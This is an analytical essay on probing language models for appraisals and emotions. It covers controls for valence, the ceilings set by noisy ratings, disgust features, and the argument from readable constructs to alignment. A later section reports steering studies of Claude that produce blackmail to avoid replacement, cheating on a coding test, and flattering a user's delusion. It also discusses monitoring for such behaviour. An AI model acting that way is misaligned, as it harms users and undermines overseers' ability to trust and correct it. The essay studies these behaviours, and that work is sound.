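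Hollowell built emotion vectors using only the embedding table, the list of vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before any layer has run. These emotion vectors correlated with valence ratings at .48 to .51, but with arousal ratings at no more than .18. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found that probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly from the first layers on. Perfect separation that early suggests that the words alone are enough to tell the two apart, and the study includes a classifier based only on word counts to check for this.

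The purchase accounts fit less well. Yeo and Jaidka asked buyers whether everything had turned out as expected, so every account should contain an answer. Yet the best of their four models predicted expectedness ratings with only 57.8% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for fairness, which they had not asked about. The comparison is rough, because the test set was small and the ratings are distributed differently, but asking about an appraisal directly evidently did not make it easy to predict. Zhan and colleagues' annotators marked fairness as "not mentioned" in about 80% of cases. This gives some reason to doubt that people usually write about fairness explicitly, though pandemic posts may differ from reviews in this respect.

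Word-count baselines are the usual control, but researchers can write texts that these baselines cannot distinguish. "I said my brother broke the camera" and "My brother said I broke the camera" contain the same words, so a word-count baseline gives them the same score for accountability. A probe that scores them differently must be using information about who did what.

For existing texts, a researcher can predict the ratings from the words, then train the probe only on what that prediction missed, which is a form of residualization. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses residualization and a baseline that lacks the model's context to examine probes for facts about places and historical figures. It also tests on continents and periods absent from the training data. The equivalent for purchases would be to train on, say, electronics and holidays and test on restaurants.

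### Is a fairness probe detecting pleasantness?

If ratings of fairness and pleasantness correlate at 0.7, pleasantness alone explains $0.7^2 = 0.49$, or 49%, of the variation in fairness. An imperfect probe for pleasantness would still predict fairness well. If its readings correlate with pleasantness at 0.9 and its errors are uncorrelated with fairness, the readings correlate with fairness at $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ and explain about 40% of the variation.

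The figure of 0.7 is an illustration, but a dataset with one good and one bad experience from each person can easily produce it. Suppose good experiences average 6 out of 7 for pleasantness and 5.5 for fairness, while bad ones average 2 and 2.5. Within each group, let pleasantness have a standard deviation of 1 and fairness one of 1.2, with no relation between them at all. The good and bad averages lie 2 points either side of the overall average for pleasantness and 1.5 points either side for fairness, so the correlation over the whole dataset is

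$$\frac{2 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{(2^2 + 1^2)(1.5^2 + 1.2^2)}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{5 \times 3.69}} \approx 0.70$$

A probe for pleasantness would explain 49% of the variation in fairness across all the accounts, but none among the bad ones. Something similar may happen with real ratings. The students in Ellsworth and Smith's study recalled only unpleasant events, and their answers to the fairness questions grouped with responsibility and control rather than with pleasantness.

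The PEACE-Reviews ratings seem to be mostly about valence. Without using a language model, Yeo and Jaidka looked for the weighted sum of the 20 appraisals that best separated the buyers' emotions. This sum mainly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and anger, disappointment, disgust and regret had similar scores. Consistent with this, their text models predicted pleasantness most accurately (74.8%), followed closely by goal relevance (73.5%) and goal conduciveness (73.0%). Yeo and Jaidka suggest that positive and negative words made pleasantness and conduciveness easier to predict than expectedness.

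Valence is also prominent inside models. Sun and colleagues averaged a model's activations over texts for each of 27 emotions and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then computed the principal components, which are the directions along which the resulting vectors differ most. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with valence at .89, and the correlation stayed above .80 through most of the middle layers. No component correlated with arousal above .54. The valence scores were the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion names, but human ratings led to nearly the same direction.

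Sun and colleagues raised the correlations to .97 for valence and .87 for arousal by combining several components. Some of that improvement could come from the extra flexibility of fitting only 27 emotions with more components, so the figure for the first component alone is better evidence.

The result holds in other models. Hollowell used 205,200 stories about 171 emotions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found correlations of .71 to .78 between the first component and human valence ratings in all six versions of Gemma 2. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports peaks of .76 and .83 in two further models, but at very different depths. In one model the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network, while in the other it peaked in the first half and, with one of two sets of stories, had fallen almost to zero by layer 18. Researchers who probe different layers could therefore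 disagree about how much valence matters.

Valence is the main axis, but not the only one. The first component accounted for only 27% to 32% of the variation among Hollowell's emotion vectors, so much of the rest could reflect differences that have little to do with pleasantness. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* likewise found that the arrangement of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal in most layers of Gemma 2 9B, but that the variation was spread over about 17 dimensions.

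Part of that spread comes from how the study measured distance. It treated two emotions as far apart if a probe could easily distinguish them, and in Gemma the probes averaged over 90% accuracy in every layer. Twenty emotions that are all equally far apart need 19 dimensions, so when nearly every pair is easy to separate, the measured number of dimensions will almost inevitably be close to 19.

These studies all concern emotions. The closest test for an appraisal is the steering experiment by Tak and colleagues. They removed pleasantness from the direction for other people's responsibility and could still use that direction to move answers between anger and guilt. So at least in Llama 1B, the direction encodes something besides pleasantness. Nobody has run the same test for fairness.

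Two good controls can test whether a fairness probe relies on valence. The easier one is to score the probe only on bad experiences, where knowing that the buyer was displeased no longer helps much. The other is to remove valence from the activations and retrain the probe. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) derives a valence axis from the average activations for nine emotions, removes that axis from the activations while the model is running, and measures how accurately the model still classifies sentiment. A researcher who uses this method for fairness should also check that a newly trained probe can no longer recover pleasantness. If it can, some valence remains, and the fairness probe may be using it.

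Statistics can do part of the same job. Suppose a fairness probe's predictions correlate at 0.75 with fairness and 0.9 with pleasantness, and the two ratings correlate at 0.7. The correlation between the predictions and fairness among events of equal pleasantness (the partial correlation) is then

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.9 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.7^2)}} \approx 0.39$$

This probe does detect something about fairness, but far less than 0.75 suggests.

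### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

A rating is partly a response to the event and partly error: a misread question, a slip, a bad mood. Reliability, written $\rho$, is the share of the variation in ratings that is not error. Even a probe that recovered the error-free part perfectly could not be expected to correlate with the ratings above

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If a construct's ratings have a reliability of 0.49, for example, the correlation between predictions and those ratings can be at most 0.7. Constructs with less reliable ratings should therefore look less readable, whatever the model encodes.

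In *Too Categorical to be Human*, the reliability was .44 with about 3.7 ratings per scenario. The standard formula for averaging converts this into the reliability for other numbers of raters, assuming that raters' errors are independent. Ellsworth and Smith report how consistently people answered related questions, and the same formula converts this into a reliability for a single question.

| Ratings | Reliability | Highest correlation to expect |
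|---|---|---|
| One person per scenario | .18 | .42 |
| Average of 3.7 people | .44 | .66 |
| Average of 20 people | .81 | .90 |
| One question on pleasantness | .63 | .79 |
| One question on certainty | .63 | .79 |
| One question on responsibility, control or fairness | .43 | .66 |

The first three rows measure whether different people agree about a scenario, and the last three measure whether one person answers similar questions consistently, so the two groups aren't comparable. Some of the disagreement in the first group comes from consistent differences between raters rather than carelessness, since people who rated some scenarios unusually tended to rate others unusually in the same way. But a probe whose only input is the scenario can't account for these differences, so the ceiling still applies.

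On these figures, noise could explain why accountability is harder to predict than pleasantness, but not why certainty is, since the certainty questions were as reliable as the pleasantness questions. The figure of .43 is probably too low, because the formula treats questions about responsibility, control and fairness as if they all measured one thing. Every student described an unpleasant event, so the reliabilities could differ for a mix of good and bad events.

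To control for differences in reliability, researchers can divide each probe's correlation by the ceiling for its ratings. For example, if one probe correlates at .50 with pleasantness and another at .42 with responsibility, dividing by ceilings of .79 and .66 gives about .63 and .64, and the apparent difference disappears. This method requires the reliability of each appraisal's ratings in the texts being probed. PEACE-Reviews has only one rating of each appraisal from each buyer, so researchers would need further ratings to estimate reliability.

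Averages over many texts are much less noisy than ratings of single texts. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, the typical appraisals of each emotion correlated at .91 between random halves of the participants, even though the ratings of single scenarios were unreliable. The correlations between emotion vectors and valence are so high partly because they compare averages for whole emotions, whereas an appraisal probe has to predict what one person felt about one event.

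### What the question brings up

The prompt can change what a probe finds. Maheswaran and Desarkar's emotion probes were more accurate when the prompt asked for the emotion. If prompts explain why some appraisals are easier to read than others, the ranking should change when the prompt asks a different question. Control, for example, might be easier to read when the model is about to give advice.

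A question about trust could also make valence more prominent. *Origins of City Reputation* (2026), which had AI agents score the trustworthiness of 100,000 Yelp reviews, checked that a review's sentiment had not driven its score, because readers tend to find negative reviews more credible than positive ones and to suspect that vague enthusiasm is advertising. Representing how pleased the writer was would therefore help a model judge a review's trustworthiness. Appraisals that go along with pleasantness would become more readable too, so the prompt and valence may jointly explain why they are easy to read.

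Valence doesn't depend on such a question, since the valence axis appeared even when Hollowell gave the models plain stories with no instructions. No comparable result exists for appraisals. Yeo and colleagues always asked about trust, and Yu and colleagues always asked about responsibility or blame. These questions may help explain why intention and obligation, which people weigh when they assign blame, were the easiest dimensions to read.

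The obvious control is to run the same texts with several different questions and with none. Another control, which takes less computation, is to put the question after the account and read the activation at the account's last word. The models in these studies process text from left to right, so the question can't affect that activation. Yeo and colleagues would first have to remove the sentence in their prompt that describes the model as an evaluator of trustworthiness, because it comes before the review.

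### Why disgust is hard for models

Disgust, an emotion rather than an appraisal, is the best-studied example of a construct that models encode weakly. Shu and colleagues had seven models choose among six emotions for texts from four collections whose writers had labelled their own feelings. The average F1 was 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise, but between 0.73 and 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness.

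To find out why, they switched off their sparse autoencoders' features one at a time and measured how much the model's score for an emotion changed. Fear relied on a few features with strong effects. Disgust relied on more features, which tended to have weaker effects. In some models the disgust features fell into groups, one for physical contamination and another for offensive behaviour. A single direction may not fit such a construct well. Accountability could have the same problem if a dataset combines blame directed at oneself, other people and circumstances.

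Disgust and anger also had the largest overlap in features of any pair of emotions. Shu and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features two emotions share divided by the number of distinct features across both. The average for disgust and anger was .12. If each emotion had ten features, sharing two of them would give 2/18, or about .11. The two sets of features also tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of .48. Anger's features were often stronger, and the models answered "anger".

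The models nevertheless encoded information about disgust. When Shu and colleagues amplified the disgust features, F1 for disgust rose from about 0.4 to 0.6, and the scores for most other emotions hardly changed. F1 for disgust reached 0.68 when they learned a separate multiplier for each emotion feature. If the disgust features had been active on texts of every kind, amplifying them would have produced false alarms. Simple amplification of the surprise features did produce false alarms, and it made the models worse at almost every emotion.

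A feature that is too weak to determine a model's answer can still be easy for a probe to read, because the probe can give it a large weight. A model's activations may therefore contain the relevant information even if the model fails to name disgust or rate control correctly. But a probe can't easily compensate for overlap between features. If the features for disgust and anger mostly respond to the same texts, a large weight amplifies both.

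The models recognised surprise worst of all the emotions, even though its features were few and strong, second only to those for fear. This is a problem for the idea that scattered, weak features make an emotion hard to recognise. Shu and colleagues point out that surprise features are often active together with those for joy, so overlap may matter more than how concentrated the features are.

Shu and colleagues partly tested the wording explanation by removing texts that contained words or word pairs closely tied to one label, balancing the remaining labels, and applying the multipliers they had already learned. The average F1 still rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about as much as on the full set. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on obvious cue words, but this result doesn't show why disgust was weak in the first place.

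The labels might be the cause, because the dataset records only one emotion and a person disgusted by a colleague's behaviour is often angry about it as well. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the models' confusion from this ambiguity. People's ratings of the two emotions also overlap. Ellsworth and Smith merged disgust and anger into one scale because their students' ratings of them were so closely correlated. But overlapping feelings alone wouldn't explain why the models consistently favour anger over disgust. A dataset in which writers rate both emotions could settle this by showing whether the models miss disgust even when the writer felt no anger.

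### What the controls have ruled out

No study has tested whether models encode an appraisal well because it helps them predict text. For the other four explanations, the published controls have ruled out the following:

| Construct | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | the prompt; single words as the whole explanation | some contribution from wording |
| Other people's responsibility, in Llama 1B | valence as the whole explanation of steering | wording, noisy labels, the prompt |
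| Intention and obligation, in the larger models of the blame study | noisy labels, for the most part | wording, valence, the prompt |
| Disgust | obvious cue words as the source of the gains from amplification | ambiguous labels, the prompt |
| Fairness, certainty and goal relevance, in the reviews | none | wording, valence, noisy labels, the prompt |

Single words can't fully explain valence because the correlation in Hollowell's models rose from about .5 in the embedding table to between .71 and .78 in the later layers. Noise is unlikely to explain the results for intention and obligation because Yu and colleagues wrote those labels into most of their scenarios. Wording remains a possible explanation because their word-based control could not take into account which person the question was about.

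The last row of the table matters most because it covers the appraisals that Yeo and colleagues describe as the most robustly encoded. Scoring the fairness probes on the bad experiences alone would test the valence explanation for fairness, without a new model or new ratings.

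## From readable constructs to claims about alignment

Besides ranking constructs in their study of online reviews, Yeo and colleagues conclude that models "internalize psychologically grounded trust signals", and that linking a model's representations to psychological theory is a principled way to evaluate whether AI behaviour aligns with human expectations. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues the goals people intend it to have, or good goals more generally, but in studies of appraisals it usually means a resemblance between models and people. There are at least four such resemblances, which the table illustrates with the example of the woman whose laptop failed after a month.

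| Meaning of alignment | What it requires in the case of fairness |
|---|---|
| Readability | A probe can predict from the activations how fair the woman found the shop's behaviour |
| Human-like structure | Fairness relates to other appraisals and to emotions as it does in people, so that unfairness goes with anger |
| Human-like influence | Lowering fairness inside the model shifts its judgements as unfairness shifts people's |
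| Agreement in answers | When someone asks the model how fair the shop was, its rating is close to people's |

A model can have some of these without the others. In Llama 1B, for instance, probes could read appraisals near the last layer, but intervening on them there had no effect. Steering moved the same model's judgements of blame in human-like directions, although its ranking of who was to blame barely correlated with the psychologists'. A model can also answer correctly using information that a linear probe mostly misses, as in the experiment with modular arithmetic.

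### The argument in five premises

Nobody seems to have set out in full the argument that leads from readable constructs to human-like evaluation. It could go like this:

1. Probes can read people's appraisals from a model's activations.
2. If probes can read the appraisals, then the appraisals relate to one another and to emotions as they do in people.
3. If these relations match, then the appraisals influence the model's judgements as they influence people's.
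4. If the influence matches, then the model's answers agree with people's.
5. A model whose answers agree with people's for these reasons evaluates events as people do.

The conclusion is that the model evaluates events as people do.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) make the best case for the argument in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They write about emotions, but their reasoning applies equally well to appraisals. They point out that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. To predict the customer's next words, a model has to register how she sees the situation, connect this with frustration, and let it affect the prediction. If it does all this well, its answers should match people's too. So the four resemblances could occur together because they have a common cause, even if none of them guarantees the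 next.

Developers then train the model to play a character, the AI assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the company's summary of the research, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. On this view, it hardly matters that the emotions belong to a character, because users deal with the character. Anthropic adds that avoiding psychological language has risks too. Someone who refuses to call a model "desperate" may overlook a measurable pattern that changes its behavior.

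### Where the steps can fail

The step from readability to structure looks easier than it is, because probes trained on human ratings will tend to reproduce the relations among those ratings. In Yeo and Ong's pooled data, anger and other people's accountability correlate at .37. Suppose that a probe for each has predictions that correlate at .9 with its own ratings, and that the probes' errors are unrelated to anything else. The two sets of predictions will then correlate at

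$$0.9 \times 0.37 \times 0.9 \approx 0.30$$

The relation between the predictions looks human-like, but the labels alone could have produced it.

A fairer test leaves human ratings out of the training. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with emotions, deriving a direction for each one from stories Claude had written. They then compared the directions with people's ratings of 45 of the emotions. The main axis of variation among the directions correlated at .81 with pleasantness, and the second at .66 with arousal. They don't find this surprising, since the emotion words alone might show a similar arrangement. The correlations are also little evidence about appraisals, because fear and anger involve different appraisals but are similar in pleasantness and arousal.

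Directions that resemble each other may not influence a model in the way their resemblance suggests. In Llama 1B, the directions for appraisals and emotions were most alike in the early layers, yet a strong push towards pleasantness in those layers made joy less common.

A construct can influence a model's judgements without the model giving the same answers as people, and steering experiments usually check only whether a judgement moves in the right direction. Suppose that people add two points of blame if someone acted deliberately and one point if they knew the risk, while a model does the reverse. Both assign more blame when either factor is present, so the model passes the test. But if one person acted deliberately without knowing the risk and another knew the risk but slipped, people will blame the first more and the model will blame the second more.

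### The emotion directions in Claude

The most detailed evidence of influence in a capable model comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" or "calm", they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. They told Claude not to use the word or a direct synonym, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

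They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion $e$ is the average for its stories minus the average over all the emotions:

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{\mathbf{x}}_k$$

Finally, they found the main axes along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues and removed them from every direction, since the axes presumably reflect topic and format more than emotion.

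To test whether the directions affect preferences, they had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, which rises with every win, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Without steering, being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

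Two further experiments concerned misconduct. In one, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model here, because the released version recognises the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. In the other experiment, Claude has to write a program that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can cheat with a formula that works for the regularly spaced lists in the tests but not for lists in general. The table shows how often Claude blackmailed or cheated when the push was 5% of the typical size of the activations.

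| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made the blackmail less common, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain it. Mild steering towards anger made blackmail more common, but under strong steering Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

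These effects are large and fit what one would expect of a desperate person. But the study didn't put people in the same situations, so the claim that the influence is human-like rests on intuition. The appraisal experiments on Llama 1B at least had psychological data for comparison.

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted directions for emotions but not for appraisals, so their study doesn't show what produces the desperation. An appraisal theorist might expect it to follow from high goal relevance, a blocked goal and little control. One could derive a direction for the appraisal of control from the same kind of stories, steer Claude along it towards less control, and measure whether activations move along the "desperate" direction. If they did, and blackmail also became more common, this would be much better evidence of human-like influence than the emotion results, because the emotion would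 follow from an evaluation, as it does in appraisal theory.

### Representing an appraisal and making one

A reader can work out that a woman blames her manager for her dismissal even if the reader doesn't blame him. The reader is representing the woman's appraisal, whereas making an appraisal requires having concerns of one's own. If "evaluates as people do" is meant in the appraisal theorists' sense, the last premise of the argument is true only if the model makes appraisals.

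Nearly all the probing results concern a model's ability to represent people's appraisals, since the probes learned to predict what writers or readers thought. Even a model that predicted every rating perfectly might have no concerns of its own.

The two abilities also need different standards of success. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for attributing beliefs to language models. The representation should be accurate and coherent, work across subjects, and affect what the model does. Zare finds good evidence that Claude's emotion directions affect its behaviour, but only partial evidence of coherence. Accuracy, she argues, has no direct counterpart, because an emotion can be appropriate to a situation but not true of it. An appraisal the model makes itself can likewise be judged only as appropriate or inappropriate,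 but its representation of someone else's appraisal can be right or wrong, because the woman either did or didn't hold her manager responsible.

Coherence may be easier to test for appraisals than for emotions. Zare notes that it is unclear which consistency rules emotions should obey, but some appraisals have obvious ones. If one person is solely responsible for an event, nobody else can be responsible for it, and rewording an account without changing the facts shouldn't change who is responsible.

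According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude's emotion directions represent anyone's emotions. They used dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently, and found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for those of the other speaker. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions, so neither set is specific to Claude. The researchers can't rule out that Claude has separate representations of its own emotions that they failed to find.

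The directions are also "local", meaning they track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. If Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's at the end. In people, by contrast, sadness after bad news persists even if the next sentence they hear is cheerful.

The researchers did look for a lasting emotional state, by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. This matters for the first premise too, because a probe can do well on held-out texts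 from one source and still fail to detect the construct elsewhere.

The study's closest example of an appraisal by Claude itself comes from a prompt in which a user writes that they feel great because they took some Tylenol and their pain is gone. If the dose is 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, the reading for "terrified" rises in the later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. This reading clearly doesn't represent the user's appraisal. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's "situational assessment", but it could equally represent how a well-informed reader would react, in which case the appraisal would not be Claude's own.

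A similar doubt applies to a coding session in which the "desperate" direction became active as Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The shortage affected Claude's own task, but human writing often describes people running out of time, so the direction could have been responding to that familiar idea. Zare argues that evidence that a system has emotions of its own would have to track its history and circumstances, beyond what the emotion concepts in human text can explain. One test would compare a coding session in which the token budget is nearly gone with one in which there are plenty of tokens but the user mentions that the office canteen closes in five minutes. If the "desperate" direction became equally active in both, it would be responding to the idea of a deadline and not to an obstacle to Claude's own task.

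### Is a fixed direction for fear an emotion?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, dispute Anthropic's claim that Claude has "functional emotions". They base their objection on two functions of emotions: interpreting situations according to context, and reorganising how a person processes information in response. Their objection doesn't depend on whether Claude has a body or feelings.

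They grant that Claude does something similar to appraisal when it registers the emotional significance of a conversation. But appraisal theory holds that the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each emotion. They argue that people construct each emotion anew through appraisal, so a consistent direction for fear looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than fear itself.

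The consistency is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it comes partly from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories gives a single direction for fear however much the stories differ. If two of them had activations of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average would be (1, 0), which keeps what they share and hides a much larger difference. The direction therefore shows that instances of fear have something in common, but they may still vary a great deal. One could check whether the activations reflect the differences in control and accountability between stories about fear of a burglar and stories about fear of an exam. Also, part of the variation that Goldenberg and Gross describe is between people, and Claude is a single model.

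Their description of the directions is still close to Anthropic's. Sofroniew and colleagues say they found representations of emotion concepts, which Claude probably learned from human text. The two sides disagree about whether a concept that changes behaviour this much should be called a functional emotion.

The second function is the harder test. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares them to flee, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing like this happens in Claude, because the model's computations have the same structure for every token and an emotion direction affects the output just as any other feature of the context does. They would be persuaded by evidence that emotion-like representations cause lasting changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of responses.

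Attention can still change in a model with a fixed structure. An attention head's weights stay the same, but how much it draws on each earlier word depends on the activations, which steering changes. One could steer a model towards "afraid" and measure whether its attention concentrates on words about the threat. An equivalent of speed is harder to find, because each token takes about the same amount of computation, but the steered model might reason for fewer tokens before acting.

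*From Encoding to Generation* found that Llama 3.2 3B gave extra attention to the emotionally relevant parts of a message while generating its reply. This shows that emotional content attracts attention, but not that an emotion-like state redirected the model's attention.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. They steered Qwen3 8B along valence, arousal and dominance. Dominance is the sense of being in control, so it resembles one of the core appraisals. Steering changed the model's reasoning accuracy and safety, and the effects accumulated when the model had to plan, decide and act over many steps. The effects didn't simply grow with steering strength, which the researchers compare to findings that people tend to perform best at moderate levels of arousal.

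That pattern could arise if strong pushes in any direction damage the output, since performance would then peak somewhere in the middle. A comparison with random directions would test this. The experiment also can't show that the state lasts by itself, because the researchers keep applying the push as the model works. A better test of persistence would be to push once, at a single word, and measure how long the effects last.

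There are few direct replies to Goldenberg and Gross. One of them, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), has the same title as their preprint. It accepts their diagnosis and attributes the problem to the use of tokens as the basic unit of processing. It proposes a different architecture but offers no new evidence about existing models. It cites the journal version of their article, which has a firmer title, *Large language models do not have emotions*.

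Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, takes a more favourable view of Anthropic's claim, though it isn't a reply. Rust compares emotion with memory. We say that a laptop has memory because it stores information for later use, without meaning that it remembers as we do. In the same way, she argues, Claude has equivalents of emotions that help it solve problems. Her example of a benefit is the coding session, in which the "desperate" pattern supposedly prompted Claude to work more efficiently. But the researchers only observed the pattern there and didn't change it. When they did steer towards "desperate", they reported blackmail, cheating and harshness, so the evidence for benefits is weaker than the evidence for harm.

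### Human-like and good

Even if all five premises were true, the model's values might still be bad. Desperate people sometimes do things they would otherwise refuse to do. If Claude resorts to blackmail more often when researchers push it towards desperation, its behaviour has become both more human-like and less acceptable.

Warmth has a similar drawback. One user in the Anthropic study believed that their paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Claude normally disagreed politely. When it was pushed towards "loving", it called the ability "a profound gift", and when it was pushed away from "loving", it became blunter. Ars Technica's *AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* (2026) reports that, in related work at the Oxford Internet Institute, models tuned to sound warmer softened difficult truths, as people tend to do.

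Human-like reactions can also accompany good conduct. The "angry" direction was active while Claude considered a request to get young, low-income players to spend more on a game of chance, which Claude refused. Whether a human-like reaction is welcome depends on the case, and comparing it with people's ratings can't settle the question. Zare makes this point about her own mathematical sketch of virtue, which can measure how far a state is from an appropriate one only after somebody has judged what is appropriate. She adds that approved outputs aren't enough, since a system may stop behaving well when the incentives or the wording of the request change.

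A developer who wants to prevent cheating may not need the model to evaluate situations as people do. Anthropic suggests monitoring the "desperate" direction as an early warning. This would work if high readings reliably preceded misconduct, whether or not the direction resembles human desperation. It could also catch cases that someone reading the transcript would miss, because steering Claude towards "desperate" sometimes made it cheat with no sign of emotion in its reasoning.

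The difference between agreeing with people and having good values is especially clear for trust. The trust labels in the study of online reviews came from strangers, who can be wrong. Suppose readers trust 70 of 100 honest reviews and 40 of 100 fake ones. They are right about 70 honest reviews and 60 fakes, or 65% of the total. A model that always agreed with them would also be right 65% of the time, and it would copy any bias behind their mistakes, such as a distrust of clumsy English.

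Yeo and colleagues hope their findings will help developers design "credible, transparent, and trustworthy" systems. But a dishonest seller could write 100 fake reviews, score them with the same model, and post only the 40 that readers would believe.
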